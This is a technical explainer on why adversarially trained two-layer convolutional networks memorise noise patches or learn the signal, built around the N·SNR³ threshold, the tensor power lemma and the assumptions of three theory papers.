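# Noise memorisation in adversarially trained networks: when the response to uninformative patches stays small, and what the bounds assume

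## What are signal patches, noise patches and the noise response?

A neural network memorises noise when it fits its training examples using random details that are unique to each one and unrelated to its label. A photograph of a cat may show whiskers, which help to recognise cats in general, and a carpet whose exact pixels help to recognise only that photograph. A large network can classify its training set perfectly using either kind of detail. Theorists study which kind it uses on artificial images where each part contains either only label information or only noise, because this lets them track the weights mathematically during training. Much of the recent work concerns adversarial training, a method for making classifiers more resistant to deliberately altered inputs, because networks trained this way often do far better on their training data than on new data.

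An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an image the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The perturbation budget ε caps the change in a stated norm: under the ℓ∞ norm no single coordinate may move by more than ε, and under the ℓ2 norm the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging change to each training input and fits the network to the altered inputs. Take N inputs Xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and a network with weights W whose output f(X) gives the predicted label by its sign. The objective is then

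min over W of (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ f(Xᵢ + δᵢ) ),

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic loss. The product y·f(X), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls towards zero as the margin grows. In practice the two halves alternate: the algorithm finds the worst δᵢ for the current weights, takes one gradient step on the weights, and repeats.

The characteristic failure of adversarial training is robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) describes it as a pattern in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The term also covers cases where accuracy on attacked test images simply stays low. Accuracy on unattacked images suffers much less. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs,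 adversarially trained networks correctly classify more than 80% of unattacked test images but only about half of attacked ones. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) tries to explain this gap.

### The patch data model

An artificial image X consists of P patches, each a vector of d numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch, in a random position, is the signal patch and equals

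α · y · u,

where u is a vector of length 1, the same for every image, and α > 0 is the signal strength. A positive image therefore carries +αu and a negative one −αu. Every other patch is a noise patch ξ, filled with Gaussian random values of standard deviation σ per coordinate, independent of the label. Most versions of the model also remove the part of ξ that points along u, so that noise and signal are exactly perpendicular.

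Li and Li compare the signal patch to the whisker of a cat or the nose of a dog, and the noise patches to the uninformative background of a photo. The comparison is loose. Real whiskers vary in angle and lighting, whereas u never changes, and real backgrounds have structure and often correlate with the class, as water does with fish. Li and Li note that an image may hold several meaningful patches, but they use only one to keep the analysis from becoming too complicated. The model still preserves the choice that matters here, because each training image has one feature that it shares with all the others and at least one that it shares with none.

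The balance between the two has a standard measure, the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α / (σ√d).

The ratio divides the length of the signal patch by the typical length of a noise patch. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it to mark where non-adversarial training passes from learning the signal to memorising the noise. Their images have two patches, one signal and one noise. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the two patches but flipped a small share of the labels and let the noise have a component along the signal.

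### The network

The classifier is about the simplest one that can still choose between signal and noise. It has m filters, each a vector w_r of d weights. The network takes the inner product of every filter with every patch, passes the result through an activation function φ, and adds everything up. In the form that Lee and Chung use,

f(X) = Σ_r Σ_p ( φ(⟨w_r, x_p⟩) − φ(−⟨w_r, x_p⟩) ), with φ(z) = max(0, z)^q and q = 3.

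The network is convolutional in the sense that the same filters apply to every patch, so it has no way of knowing in advance where the signal patch sits. The subtraction lets a filter vote for either label. With an odd power the two terms combine into z^q, and for q = 3 the margin splits cleanly in two:

y·f(X) = α³ Σ_r ⟨w_r, u⟩³ + y Σ_r Σ_noise ⟨w_r, ξ⟩³.

The first sum is the contribution of the signal, and the second is the contribution of the noise patches. Training can increase the margin through either sum.

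Ordinary networks use the plain rectifier, or ReLU, which is the case q = 1. Theorists prefer a power of about 3 because it makes proofs easier. ReLU has a kink at zero, and raising it to a power smooths the kink away. The power also makes filters grow at different speeds. The slope of z³ is 3z², so a filter whose response to a patch is twice as large receives an update four times as large from that patch, and the filter that starts with the largest response increases its lead. A proof can then follow that filter and bound the others. Kou and colleagues explain that under plain ReLU every active filter grows at the same speed, so they had to track all the filters at once. They still found a sharp boundary between harmless and harmful memorisation in ordinary training, so the existence of such a boundary does not depend on the power, although its location does.

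Some non-linearity seems necessary to explain why adversarially trained networks can fail to generalise robustly. Li and Li point to earlier results in which adversarially trained linear models do generalise robustly in certain settings, and such models cannot reproduce that failure.

### What a trained filter consists of

Training starts from random weights, each Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀, the initialisation scale. Every gradient step then adds to a filter some multiple of each patch in the training set. For q = 3 the step is

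w_r ← w_r + (3η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ Σ_p ⟨w_r, x_{i,p}⟩² x_{i,p},

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the loss derivative, a factor between 0 and 1 that nears 0 once the network fits sample i with a wide margin. Nothing but training patches ever enters the filter. The signal patches all lie along u, so their contributions merge into a single term, while each noise patch keeps a term of its own. With one noise patch per image, a filter at any moment of training therefore has the form

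w_r = w_r(start) + γ_r u + Σᵢ ρ_{r,i} ξᵢ / ‖ξᵢ‖².

Cao and colleagues introduced this signal-noise decomposition. In high dimension the vectors involved are linearly independent, so each filter can be written this way with only one set of coefficients. The coefficient γ_r measures how much of the signal filter r has learned, and ρ_{r,i} measures how much it has memorised the noise in training image i. If ρ_{r,7} is large, the filter contains a copy of the noise in image 7.

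The form carries over to adversarial training because Li and Li, and later Lee and Chung, let the training adversary change only the signal patch, and only along that patch's own direction. An attacked signal patch is therefore still a multiple of u, and the noise patches are unchanged. Training against an adversary that could alter the noise patches would add extra directions to the filters.

The noise response is the inner product ⟨w_r, ξᵢ⟩ of a filter with a noise patch from the training set. Putting the decomposition into it gives

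⟨w_r, ξᵢ⟩ = ⟨w_r(start), ξᵢ⟩ + ρ_{r,i} + Σ_{k≠i} ρ_{r,k} ⟨ξ_k, ξᵢ⟩ / ‖ξ_k‖².

The first term comes from the random initialisation, the second from memorisation of this patch, and the sum from the memorised noise of other images. The signal term drops out because u is perpendicular to the noise. Because the decomposition divides by ‖ξᵢ‖², ρ_{r,i} is directly comparable to a response. Lee and Chung leave the division out, so their coefficients look much smaller and must be multiplied by the squared length of the patch before they can be compared to a response.

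Noise memorisation means that the noise response grows until it alone can determine the network's output on that training sample. The threshold is fairly sharp because the network cubes its responses. A response of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the output, a response of 1 adds 1, and a response of 2 adds 8.

### Three sizes

Bounds on the noise response depend on three facts about random vectors in high dimension. The numerical examples use d = 10,000 and σ = 0.1.

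A noise patch has length about σ√d, here 10. Its squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates, each σ² on average, so it averages σ²d = 100. The squared length varies little, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, because the deviations of the 10,000 independent terms largely cancel.

The inner product of two independent noise patches has a typical size of about σ²√d, here 1, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. It is a sum of d products, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ², so its typical size grows only like √d. A patch's inner product with itself is 100. Different noise patches are therefore almost perpendicular, and the fraction ⟨ξ_k, ξᵢ⟩/‖ξ_k‖² in the leakage term has a typical size of about 1/√d, or one hundredth. Memorising one image barely changes the response to another, though the leakage from many images can add up.

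The same argument, applied to a random filter and a random patch, gives an initial noise response of about σ₀σ√d. In the running example, with σ₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.1. The initial response to a signal patch is about σ₀α, so the SNR is also the ratio of the signal response to the noise response before training. In the example, the two responses are about equal when the signal strength α is 10.

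These are typical values, but a proof needs bounds that hold for every patch, pair and filter at once, which adds a logarithmic factor. Lee and Chung bound all inner products between different noise patches by 2σ²√(d·log(16N²P²/δ)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 100 images of two patches each and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 8.5 rather than the typical 1, still far below 100. Cao and colleagues prove nearly identical bounds for their two-patch images, and also give a lower bound on the initial response. For each noise patch, some filter starts with a response of at least σ₀σ√d/4.

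### Test error, and why fitted noise does not transfer

Li and Li define the two errors that matter on new data. The clean test error is the probability that the network misclassifies a fresh image:

P( sign f(X) ≠ y ).

The robust test error is the probability that some change within the budget makes it misclassify a fresh image:

P( sign f(X + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

The robust error is never lower than the clean error, because δ = 0 is always within the budget. The robust training error is the robust error computed over the training images. In robust overfitting, it is near zero while the robust test error stays high.

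A small construction shows how noise can satisfy the training set and be worthless elsewhere. Keep d = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, take 100 training images with one noise patch each, and build a single filter by hand with no signal in it at all:

w = Σᵢ yᵢ ξᵢ / ‖ξᵢ‖².

On training image k the noise response is y_k plus leakage from the 99 other images. Each leak is about 0.01 with a random sign, so they add up to roughly 0.1. The response is therefore close to +1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones, and the network labels all hundred correctly. The filter does not contain the noise patch of a new image, so the response there is only leakage, about 0.1 in size, with a sign unrelated to the label. Cubing reduces the output to about ±0.001, and the prediction is no better than chance. Cao and colleagues make the general point that once the dimension exceeds the number of training images, a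 classifier that depends only on the noise can fit the training set perfectly and still predict at random on test data.

The hand-built filter also has zero robust training error, at least against the restricted adversary of Li and Li, because it is perpendicular to u and changes along the signal direction do not alter its output. On fresh images its clean error is one half, so its robust error is at least one half.

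## Why does the response to noise stay small while the signal is learned?

Every training image pushes the weights towards the signal, but only one image pushes them towards any given noise patch, so the signal response usually becomes large first. The network then classifies the training images with a wide margin, which shrinks the loss derivatives and nearly stops the growth of the noise response. Without this second step, even slow growth would end in memorisation if it continued for long enough.

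### One gradient step

Take a single filter w and follow two numbers:

s = ⟨w, u⟩ and v = yᵢ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩.

The number s measures how far the filter points along the signal direction, so the filter's response to a signal patch has size αs. The number v is the noise response for training image i, with the sign chosen so that a positive v helps classify that image correctly. For q = 3, a gradient step multiplies each patch x of each image k by 3ηg_k y_k⟨w, x⟩²/N and adds the results to the filter.

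The inner product of the whole step with u gives the change in s, and only the signal patches contribute to it. The signal patch of image k is αy_k u, so its squared response is α²s², and the two label factors cancel. Each image contributes 3ηα³g_k s²/N, and the N contributions add up to

s ← s + 3ηα³ ḡ s²,

where ḡ is the average loss derivative over the training set.

The change in v is the inner product of the same step with yᵢξᵢ. Now the signal patches drop out. The noise patch of image i contributes in proportion to its squared length σ²d, and the other images contribute only leakage:

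v ← v + (3ησ²d/N) gᵢ v² + leakage.

With N = 100 and d = 10,000, the leakage is typically about a tenth of the main term. Proofs usually allow for the worst case, in which all the leaks have the same sign, so they require a higher dimension. The calculations below omit the leakage.

The growth of the noise response v contains a factor 1/N that the growth of the signal response s lacks. All N images contain the same signal vector u, so their contributions to the growth of s add up, whereas the noise vector ξᵢ occurs only in image i. If the training set contained a second, exact copy of image i, the response to its noise would grow twice as fast.

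For a general power q, each step increases the signal response by qηα^q ḡ s^(q−1) and the noise response by (qησ²d/N) gᵢ v^(q−1). Li and Li derive recursions of this form for adversarial training. Cao and colleagues had already derived them for ordinary training, using the coefficients γ and ρ instead of the responses. The coefficients are easier to work with because each one only increases or only decreases during training, whereas leakage can make a response fall as well as rise.

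### How long each response takes

Before training the output is close to zero, so every loss derivative is close to 1/2. While that lasts, both recursions have the form x ← x + cx² with a constant c. For small steps the solution is

x(t) = x(0) / (1 − t/T), where T = 1/(c·x(0)).

The formula goes to infinity at time T. A real network leaves this regime a little earlier, when the response is large enough to change the loss derivative, but T is a good estimate of when that happens. The typical starting values are σ₀ for s and σ₀σ√d for v. Putting them in and leaving out numerical constants gives a signal time and a noise time:

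T₀ ≈ 1/(ηα³σ₀)

T₁ ≈ N/(ησ₀σ³d^(3/2)).

The learning rate and the initialisation scale appear in both times and cancel in the ratio:

T₁/T₀ = Nα³/(σ³d^(3/2)) = N·SNR³.

For a general power q, the ratio is N·SNR^q. The signal response becomes large first if this ratio is well above 1, and the noise response becomes large first if it is well below 1.

The ratio contains a factor of N because the images share the signal. It contains two powers of the SNR because a longer patch changes its own response more in each step. The other q − 2 powers arise because the response to the longer patch is already larger at random initialisation, and a higher q magnifies that difference.

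If the signal patch is longer than the noise patches, the ratio exceeds 1 for any number of images. The number of images determines the outcome only when the SNR is below 1, and the network then needs more than about SNR^(−q) images to learn the signal. At an SNR of 0.2, this threshold is 125 images for q = 3 and 625 for q = 4.

### The tensor power lemma

At time T₀, when the signal response has become large, the noise response given by the formula is v(0)/(1 − T₀/T₁). It has grown by 1% if the ratio T₁/T₀ is 100 and by 11% if the ratio is 10. Even at a ratio of 2, it has only doubled.

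The slower response moves so little because this kind of growth happens almost entirely at the end. When a response x grows at a rate proportional to x², the first doubling takes half of the total time, the next takes a quarter, and so on. Exponential growth would separate the two responses much less. If one grew a thousandfold, the other, with half the growth rate, would grow about thirtyfold in the same time.

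The tensor power lemma is the general version of this comparison. It is named after the tensor power method, an algorithm that finds the components of a multi-dimensional array by repeatedly raising them to a power until the largest dominates. Neural network theorists use the form from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), a study of why averaging several separately trained networks improves accuracy.

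The lemma concerns two positive sequences x and y and a power q of at least 3. In each step, x grows by at least ηC·x^(q−1) and y grows by at most ηSC·y^(q−1). The factor C may change from step to step within constant bounds, and S is the ratio of y's rate to x's in these bounds. If x starts slightly above S^(1/(q−2)) times the initial value of y, then y is still within a logarithmic factor of its initial value when x first reaches a constant size.

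In the patch model, x is the response αs to a signal patch and y is the noise response v. The rate for x is proportional to α² and the rate for y to σ²d/N, so S = 1/(N·SNR²). The ratio of the starting values is SNR, so the lemma's condition becomes SNR^(q−2) ≥ 1/(N·SNR²), which is equivalent to N·SNR^q ≥ 1. The factor C stands for the loss derivative. Because C may vary, the comparison requires only that the loss derivative is similar for all images and has not yet become small. It need not equal 1/2.

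Allen-Zhu and Li state the lemma for a rate ratio S of constant order. Later papers adapted it:

- *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022) lets S change during training. If the faster sequence also starts with a lead of a factor log d, the slower one changes by only a small fraction of its starting value.
- *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) treats the quadratic case, which corresponds to q = 3. If the growth rate is at least c, a sequence reaches a given level within about 3/(c·x(0)) steps, plus a term that depends only logarithmically on the level. The starting value therefore matters far more than the exact level that counts as large.
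- *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) states a version in which both sequences have the same rate and one starts ahead by a fixed factor. It includes an explicit limit on the learning rate, since with large steps a sequence could overshoot its target in one jump.

### The threshold in ordinary training

Cao and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in non-adversarial training, N·SNR^q determines whether a network mainly learns the signal or memorises the noise. They proved one theorem for each side of the threshold.

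When N·SNR^q exceeds a logarithmic factor, some filter learns the signal to constant size, and every noise coefficient stays at about the size of the initial noise response, σ₀σ√d. The training loss becomes as small as desired at some point in training. At that point, the test loss (the average logistic loss on fresh images) is at most six times the training loss plus exp(−N²).

When N·SNR^q is below 1 by a logarithmic factor, the network instead memorises the noise of every training image. The signal coefficient stays near its starting size, and the test loss remains at a constant level however small the training loss becomes. The training loss goes to zero on both sides of the threshold, so it cannot be used to tell whether the network has learned the signal or memorised the noise.

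The proof of the first stage does not need the full tensor power lemma. It shows by induction that while every noise coefficient is below half of σ₀σ√d, each step adds at most a fixed small amount. This gives a lower bound on the number of steps the noise coefficients need to pass that level. For the signal, the proof replaces the true growth with slower exponential growth, which gives an upper bound on the time needed to learn it. If N·SNR^q is large enough, the upper bound is smaller than the lower bound, so the signal is learned while the noise coefficients are still small. Using the slower growth adds a logarithmic factor to the upper bound, which is one reason the theorem requires N·SNR^q to be well above 1.

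Another reason is that the theorem has to hold for the worst noise patch, not just a typical one. With 10 filters and 100 images there are 1,000 initial noise responses, and the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The signal has only 10, and the largest is about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The fastest noise response therefore becomes large in roughly half the time the ratio suggests.

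### A worked example

The table shows one filter with α = 10, d = 10,000, N = 100, q = 3 and a learning rate of 0.001. The initialisation scale is σ₀ = 0.001, a tenth of the value used earlier, so that all the responses start well below 1. The loss derivative stays at 1/2, and a response counts as large when it reaches 1.

| Noise σ | SNR | N·SNR³ | Steps until the signal response is large | Steps until the noise response is large | Growth of the slower response by the time the faster is large |
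|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 660 | 66,000 | noise grows by 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 660 | 510 | signal grows about fourfold |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 660 | 60 | signal grows by 10% |

In the first row, the signal patch and the noise patch are equally long and start with equal responses. The response to the signal becomes large a hundred times sooner, entirely because 100 images share the signal patch.

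Raising σ to 0.5 makes each noise patch five times as long and divides the ratio by 125. The noise response now becomes large first, by a narrow margin. By then the signal response has grown from 0.01 to only about 0.04, and its cube contributes less than 0.0001 to the output. The network therefore fits a typical image through its noise. It could still rely on the signal for an image whose noise happened to get a weak initial response from every filter.

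The theorems of Cao and colleagues do not cover a near tie such as this ratio of 0.8, which falls in a band between their two regimes where the theorems do not determine the test loss. The band is narrow on a logarithmic scale. In the third row, the noise response is large after a tenth of the time needed to learn the signal, when the response to the signal has hardly changed.

The example shows the sizes involved but does not satisfy the theorems' conditions. For q = 3, the proof requires a dimension of about m⁴N⁴, up to logarithmic factors, which is 10¹² for 10 filters and 100 images. The explicit condition on N·SNR³ is also far stricter than the heuristic. For the first row, with 10 filters and a 1% chance of failure, it requires a ratio of about 1.4 million times an unspecified constant. The proofs establish how the threshold scales with N and the SNR, but not that a particular network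 with a ratio of 100 is safe, although the calculation suggests that it is.

### Why the noise response stops growing

In the first row of the table, the noise response would still reach 1 after 66,000 steps if the loss derivative stayed at 1/2. The network would then have memorised every training image, even though it had learned the signal long before. A high ratio T₁/T₀ only delays the growth of the noise response, and the loss derivative has to fall for that growth to stop.

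For image i the loss derivative is

gᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(yᵢ f(Xᵢ))).

The magnitude of the logistic loss derivative is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Once the signal response is large, it widens the margins of all the training images together, so every loss derivative shrinks.

A small loss derivative could still do harm over millions of steps, so the proofs bound its sum over time. The growth of the signal supplies such a bound. Once αs is at least 1, the signal recursion adds at least 3ηα²ḡ to αs in every step. Adding up all later steps gives

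Σ_t ḡ ≤ (total later increase in αs) / (3ηα²).

The increase on the right is small because the margin grows like the cube of αs and the loss derivative falls exponentially with the margin. In the first row of the table, with a single filter, αs rises only from 1 to about 2.6 over a million further steps. The loss derivatives from those steps therefore add up to at most about 5, compared with about 330 from the first 660 steps. The noise response began at 0.0100, reached 0.0101 when the signal became large, and is still about 0.0101 a million steps later.

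Allen-Zhu and Li use an argument of this kind in their more complicated model. Each step increases the signal coefficients by at least a constant times η times the average remaining error. Since the coefficients cannot exceed a logarithmic size, the error summed over the steps is bounded.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar bound with a different argument. They construct a set of target weights, equal to the initial weights plus a large amount of signal, and show that each step reduces the squared distance to the target by an amount proportional to the current loss, up to a small allowance for the training loss they aim for. The distance is finite at the start and cannot become negative, so the sum of the losses over the rest of the training period is bounded, of order m³/(ηα²) up to logarithmic factors. The loss derivative never exceeds the loss, so its sum is also bounded. They conclude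 that the bound on the noise coefficients at most doubles in this second stage, from half of σ₀σ√d to σ₀σ√d.

If the noise response becomes large first, the network fits each training image through its noise. The loss derivatives then shrink, and the signal response stops growing before it is useful. A network that has memorised its training set therefore does not learn the signal later, even though the signal would help with every image.

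For the response to noise to stay small, the loss derivative has to fall for each image separately, because the response to each noise patch grows with the loss derivative of its own image. The average can be low while the derivative is still large for some images, as in the model of Allen-Zhu and Li. In that model, each class has two features, and most images show both clearly. A minority, called single-view images, show only one clearly, and the network may not have learned that one.

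For the ordinary images, the average loss derivative sums to at most about k/η over the training steps after the signal is learned, where k is the number of classes. For a single-view image the bound is about N/η, or larger if the learned feature is very faint in that image. A noise patch in the model has length about 1, so each step changes the noise response by roughly η/N times the loss derivative. A total of N/η is therefore just enough to raise the response to about 1. The network fits most of the single-view images by memorising their noise. This happens in training without an adversary, and in a network that has learned a genuine signal for every class.

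### What an adversary changes

Lee and Chung study samples whose feature the network cannot represent. The loss derivative stays high on these samples, and the remaining gradient leads to noise memorisation. In adversarial training, the attack can similarly keep the loss derivative high on images whose feature the network has learned well.

Since the training adversary in these models changes only the signal patch, its best attack on a network that uses the signal is to shorten that patch from α to α − ε. The margin of the perturbed image is then

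(α − ε)³ Σ_r ⟨w_r, u⟩³ + the contribution of the noise patches,

and the loss derivative depends on this smaller margin. Suppose that the budget is half the signal strength and that the learned signal gives an unperturbed image a margin of 8. The perturbed image has a margin of only 1. Its loss derivative is 0.27, where the unperturbed image would have 0.0003, and the response to its noise keeps growing.

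With a modest budget this merely delays the end of the growth, because the signal response can increase until the perturbed images have wide margins as well. A larger budget can reverse the order in which the two responses become large. If the network trains only on perturbed images, α − ε takes the place of α in the signal recursion, and the ratio becomes

N · ((α − ε)/(σ√d))³.

In the first row of the table, a budget of 5 lowers the ratio from 100 to 12.5, so the signal still becomes large well before the noise. A budget of 8 lowers it to 0.8, the same effect as making the noise five times stronger.

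A favourable ratio on unperturbed images therefore does not guarantee that the response to noise stays small. Li and Li ran a simulation with 20 training images and an SNR of 1, so N·SNR³ was 20. They put 90% of the loss weight on perturbed images and set the perturbation budget equal to the full signal strength. The network memorised the noise in all 20 images.

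## What do the bounds assume about dimension, noise, data and the attack?

The ratio N·SNR³ predicts which response becomes large first, but the proofs behind this prediction need further conditions on the dimension, the random weights, the data and the adversary. Three analyses of adversarial training state these conditions. Two of them, one by Lee and Chung and one by Li and Li, use the patch model described so far and prove that the network memorises noise in some circumstances. Li and Li's earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), shows instead that in a related model the noise response stays near its starting size and the trained network resists attacks on new images.

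The 2024 model gives each class a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many, like fur texture that blends into the background. Every patch also contains Gaussian noise, including those with a feature. The perturbation budget is larger than β, the strength of the non-robust feature, but much smaller than α, the strength of the robust one. Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature because so many patches contain it, while adversarial training mainly learns the robust feature.

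The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors. P is the number of patches, m is the number of filters and η is the learning rate. "Polynomial in d" means some fixed power of d.

| | Li and Li, 2024 | Li and Li, 2025 | Lee and Chung, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension d against sample size N | N polynomial in d | N polynomial in d | d at least m²P²N² |
| Noise scale σ | 1/√d | a negative power of d | no fixed value; limited through α and ε |
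| Initialisation scale σ₀ | 1/√d | 1/√d | below 1/(σ√d), 1/α and 1/(σd), each divided by powers of m and P |
| Signal strength α | constant, much larger than ε | a power of d, large enough that the SNR grows with d | at least σ√d/N^(1/3) |
| Perturbation budget ε | constant, larger than β | just below α | above σm√P, below α and 1/(mσ₀d) |
| Activation | cubic near zero, then linear | odd power, cubic in the proof | cubic |
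| Width m | a power of log d | proportional to N | at least log N, at most a power of log d |
| Training time | polynomial in d, divided by η | polynomial in d | at least N/(ησ₀σ³d^(3/2)) |
| Patches the training attack may change | all | signal patch only | signal patch only |

Both papers by Li and Li choose specific powers of d to simplify the calculations and note that only the relationships between the quantities matter. Lee and Chung state inequalities instead, so a reader can trace each condition to the step that uses it. They call their conditions sufficient, so a network that violates one may still behave as the theorem predicts.

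### The two effects of dimension

Noise patches are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so what a filter memorises from one image has less effect on its response to another. In the worst case, the effects of all N images have the same sign and add up to about Nσ²√d, which stays below the image's own contribution of σ²d when d exceeds N².

If the leaks between images had random signs, they would largely cancel, and d above N would be enough. Lee and Chung's proof cannot assume random signs, because the amount each image leaks depends on training, which depends on all the noise patches. The proof therefore adds up the absolute values, which requires a larger d. Without this condition, the response to an image's noise could depend mostly on what the network had memorised from other images, and the proof would not establish whether the response grows. If N exceeds d, the noise patches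 are linearly dependent, so the coefficients that measure memorisation are not unique.

For 100 images of two patches and a 1% chance of failure, one step of the proof already requires a dimension of about 11 million. With ten filters and 66,000 training steps, the full condition requires about 10¹² times an unspecified constant, and logarithmic terms contribute a factor of about 300,000 to that figure. In the simulation by Li and Li, the network memorised the noise in all 20 training images with a dimension of only 100, which is below N² = 400. Memorisation evidently does not need as large a dimension as the worst-case argument does.

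Higher dimension can also work against the signal. At a fixed σ, more coordinates make a noise patch longer, and the network memorises longer patches faster. In the running example, with α = 10, N = 100 and σ = 0.1, raising d from 10,000 to 40,000 doubles the noise patch's length from 10 to 20. This lowers the SNR from 1 to 0.5 and N·SNR³ from 100 to 12.5. The signal still takes about 660 steps to learn, but the noise response becomes large after about 8,300 steps instead of 66,000. Halving σ to 0.05 returns the length to 10 and N·SNR³ to 100, while the patches remain closer to perpendicular. High dimension is therefore harmless only if the noise per coordinate shrinks like 1/√d. The 2024 analysis ensures this by setting σ = 1/√d, which gives noise patches a length of about 1 in every dimension.

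That analysis also needs many samples relative to the dimension, whereas Lee and Chung need few. Its noise is added to the features, so once a filter responds strongly to a feature, the activation is in its linear part. Each step then changes the noise response by about η/N times the image's loss derivative, however small the response is. The loss derivatives of one image add up to about 1/η over training, so the total change is about 1/N. The noise response starts at about 1/√d, and it stays near that size only if N is at least √d, or equivalently N² is at least d.

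Leakage does not rule out so many samples. Each step averages over the N images, so the leakage per step is at most about η/√d regardless of N. If it shrinks along with the loss derivatives, its total is also about 1/√d. The leakage can then exceed the image's own contribution, which doesn't matter for an upper bound on the response. But Lee and Chung also want to prove that memorisation happens in some cases, and that requires the image's own contribution to exceed the leakage.

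### Signal strength, noise scale and sample size

Lee and Chung's lower limit on α is equivalent to the condition N·SNR³ > 1 with a logarithmic margin. Only images whose signal the network can represent count towards N, because the others do not help it learn the signal.

Together with the condition on dimension, this requires N to lie between SNR⁻³ and √d. Even before constants and logarithms narrow that range, no N satisfies both conditions unless the SNR exceeds d^(−1/6), which is about 0.22 at d = 10,000. At that dimension, an SNR of 0.2 would require at least 125 images, but the condition on dimension allows at most 100.

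Li and Li's 2025 analysis makes the stronger assumption that the SNR grows with d. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a network cannot classify even unperturbed images well when the SNR is very low. The proof also uses the assumption to limit leakage. Its bound on leakage is about Pσ²√d/α, with no factor of N because it uses the loss derivatives averaged over the training set. The initial noise response is about σ, since σ₀ is about 1/√d, so the leakage bound is about P/SNR times the initial response. At a low SNR, leakage could outweigh the noise response before that response had grown, and the proof could no longer show that the network memorises the noise.

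The 2025 proof also limits the number of images, N, more tightly than "polynomial in d" suggests. One step requires training to end before the small amount of signal left in the perturbed images has accumulated much. Training must also last long enough for the noise response to become large. When most of the loss weight is on perturbed images, both conditions can hold only if N is below about σd/SNR⁴, which is less than d because σ is below 1 and the SNR is above 1.

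Training time has a similar role in Lee and Chung's conditions. Training must last at least as long as the noise response takes to become large, because the response is small in a shorter run whether or not the network would eventually have memorised the noise. The upper bounds on the responses depend on the number of steps T only through log T. For example, the signal response αs is at most 3(log T)^(1/3), or about 7 after a million steps.

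### Random weights and the number of filters

The initialisation scale σ₀ cancels out of the ratio, but it has to be small so that the outcome depends on training rather than on the random initial weights. In the running example, with σ = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.001, a typical noise response starts at 0.01 and adds a millionth to the output after cubing. With σ₀ = 0.1, the response would start at about 1, and the untrained network would already give confident outputs from noise, with the wrong sign for half of the images.

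Random weights also give an adversary something to exploit. If an ℓ∞ adversary moves each coordinate of a patch by ε against the sign of the corresponding weight, it changes the response by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a random filter this is about

0.8 · ε · σ₀ · d.

The change grows in proportion to d, while the response to a random noise patch grows only in proportion to √d. At d = 10,000 and σ₀ = 0.001, a budget of 0.1 can change the response by 0.8, which is eighty times the response's typical starting value.

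Lee and Chung exclude this by keeping ε·m·σ₀·d below a small constant. Their budget ε must also exceed σm√P, which is 1.4 for ten filters and two patches. The running example would then need a σ₀ below about 0.000007, less than a hundredth of the value used so far. Both responses would then take more than a hundred times as long to grow.

Li and Li's 2024 analysis has no such condition. With σ₀ = 1/√d and a constant budget ε, an attack through the random part of a filter could gain about 0.8ε√d, which is 80 at d = 10,000 and ε = 1. The network's learned output for the correct class is only of order log d, or about 9 at the same d. The robustness proof, as written, bounds an attack's gain along the features but not through the random weights. Unless training also shrinks those weights, the theorem seems to need a smaller initialisation.

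The number of filters matters because of the cubic activation. A filter whose noise response starts on the helpful side of zero grows away from it, while one that starts on the wrong side slows down as it approaches zero and, leakage aside, never crosses. To memorise an image, the network needs at least one filter that starts on the helpful side. With ten filters, a given noise patch has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having no such filter, and the chance that this happens for at least one of 100 images is about 9%. Lee and Chung therefore require at least a multiple of log N filters. They also cap the number, because the outputs from random weights, and the gains from attacking them, add up over filters. The 2025 analysis uses a number of filters proportional to N, far above the minimum.

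To rule out overshooting, the learning rate must also be below 1/α² and 1/(σ²d), up to constants and logarithms. Both limits are 0.01 in the running example.

### What the data must look like

All three analyses use isotropic noise, which varies equally in every direction, but real backgrounds vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the noise varied in only 100 of the 10,000 directions but the patches kept their length. Memorising one image would then change the response to another by about a tenth, not a hundredth. With 100 memorised images, a new image's noise would produce an output of about 1 rather than 0.001. The memorised noise would then interfere with the classification of unperturbed images, whereas isotropic noise hardly affects it. The number of directions in which the background varies therefore matters more than the number of pixels.

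A background related to the label acts as a second signal. If grass appears mainly behind one class and water mainly behind the other, the contributions of all the images add up, and the factor 1/N that slows memorisation disappears. The non-robust feature in the 2024 analysis is a background of this kind. In its simulation, one patch contained the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen patches contained the non-robust feature at strength 1. With a cubic activation, this gives 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the background, so ordinary training favoured the background. The attack budget of 1.2 was large enough to erase a feature of strength 1 but not one of strength 2, and adversarial training shifted the network to the robust feature. A budget well below 1 could not have erased the background feature.

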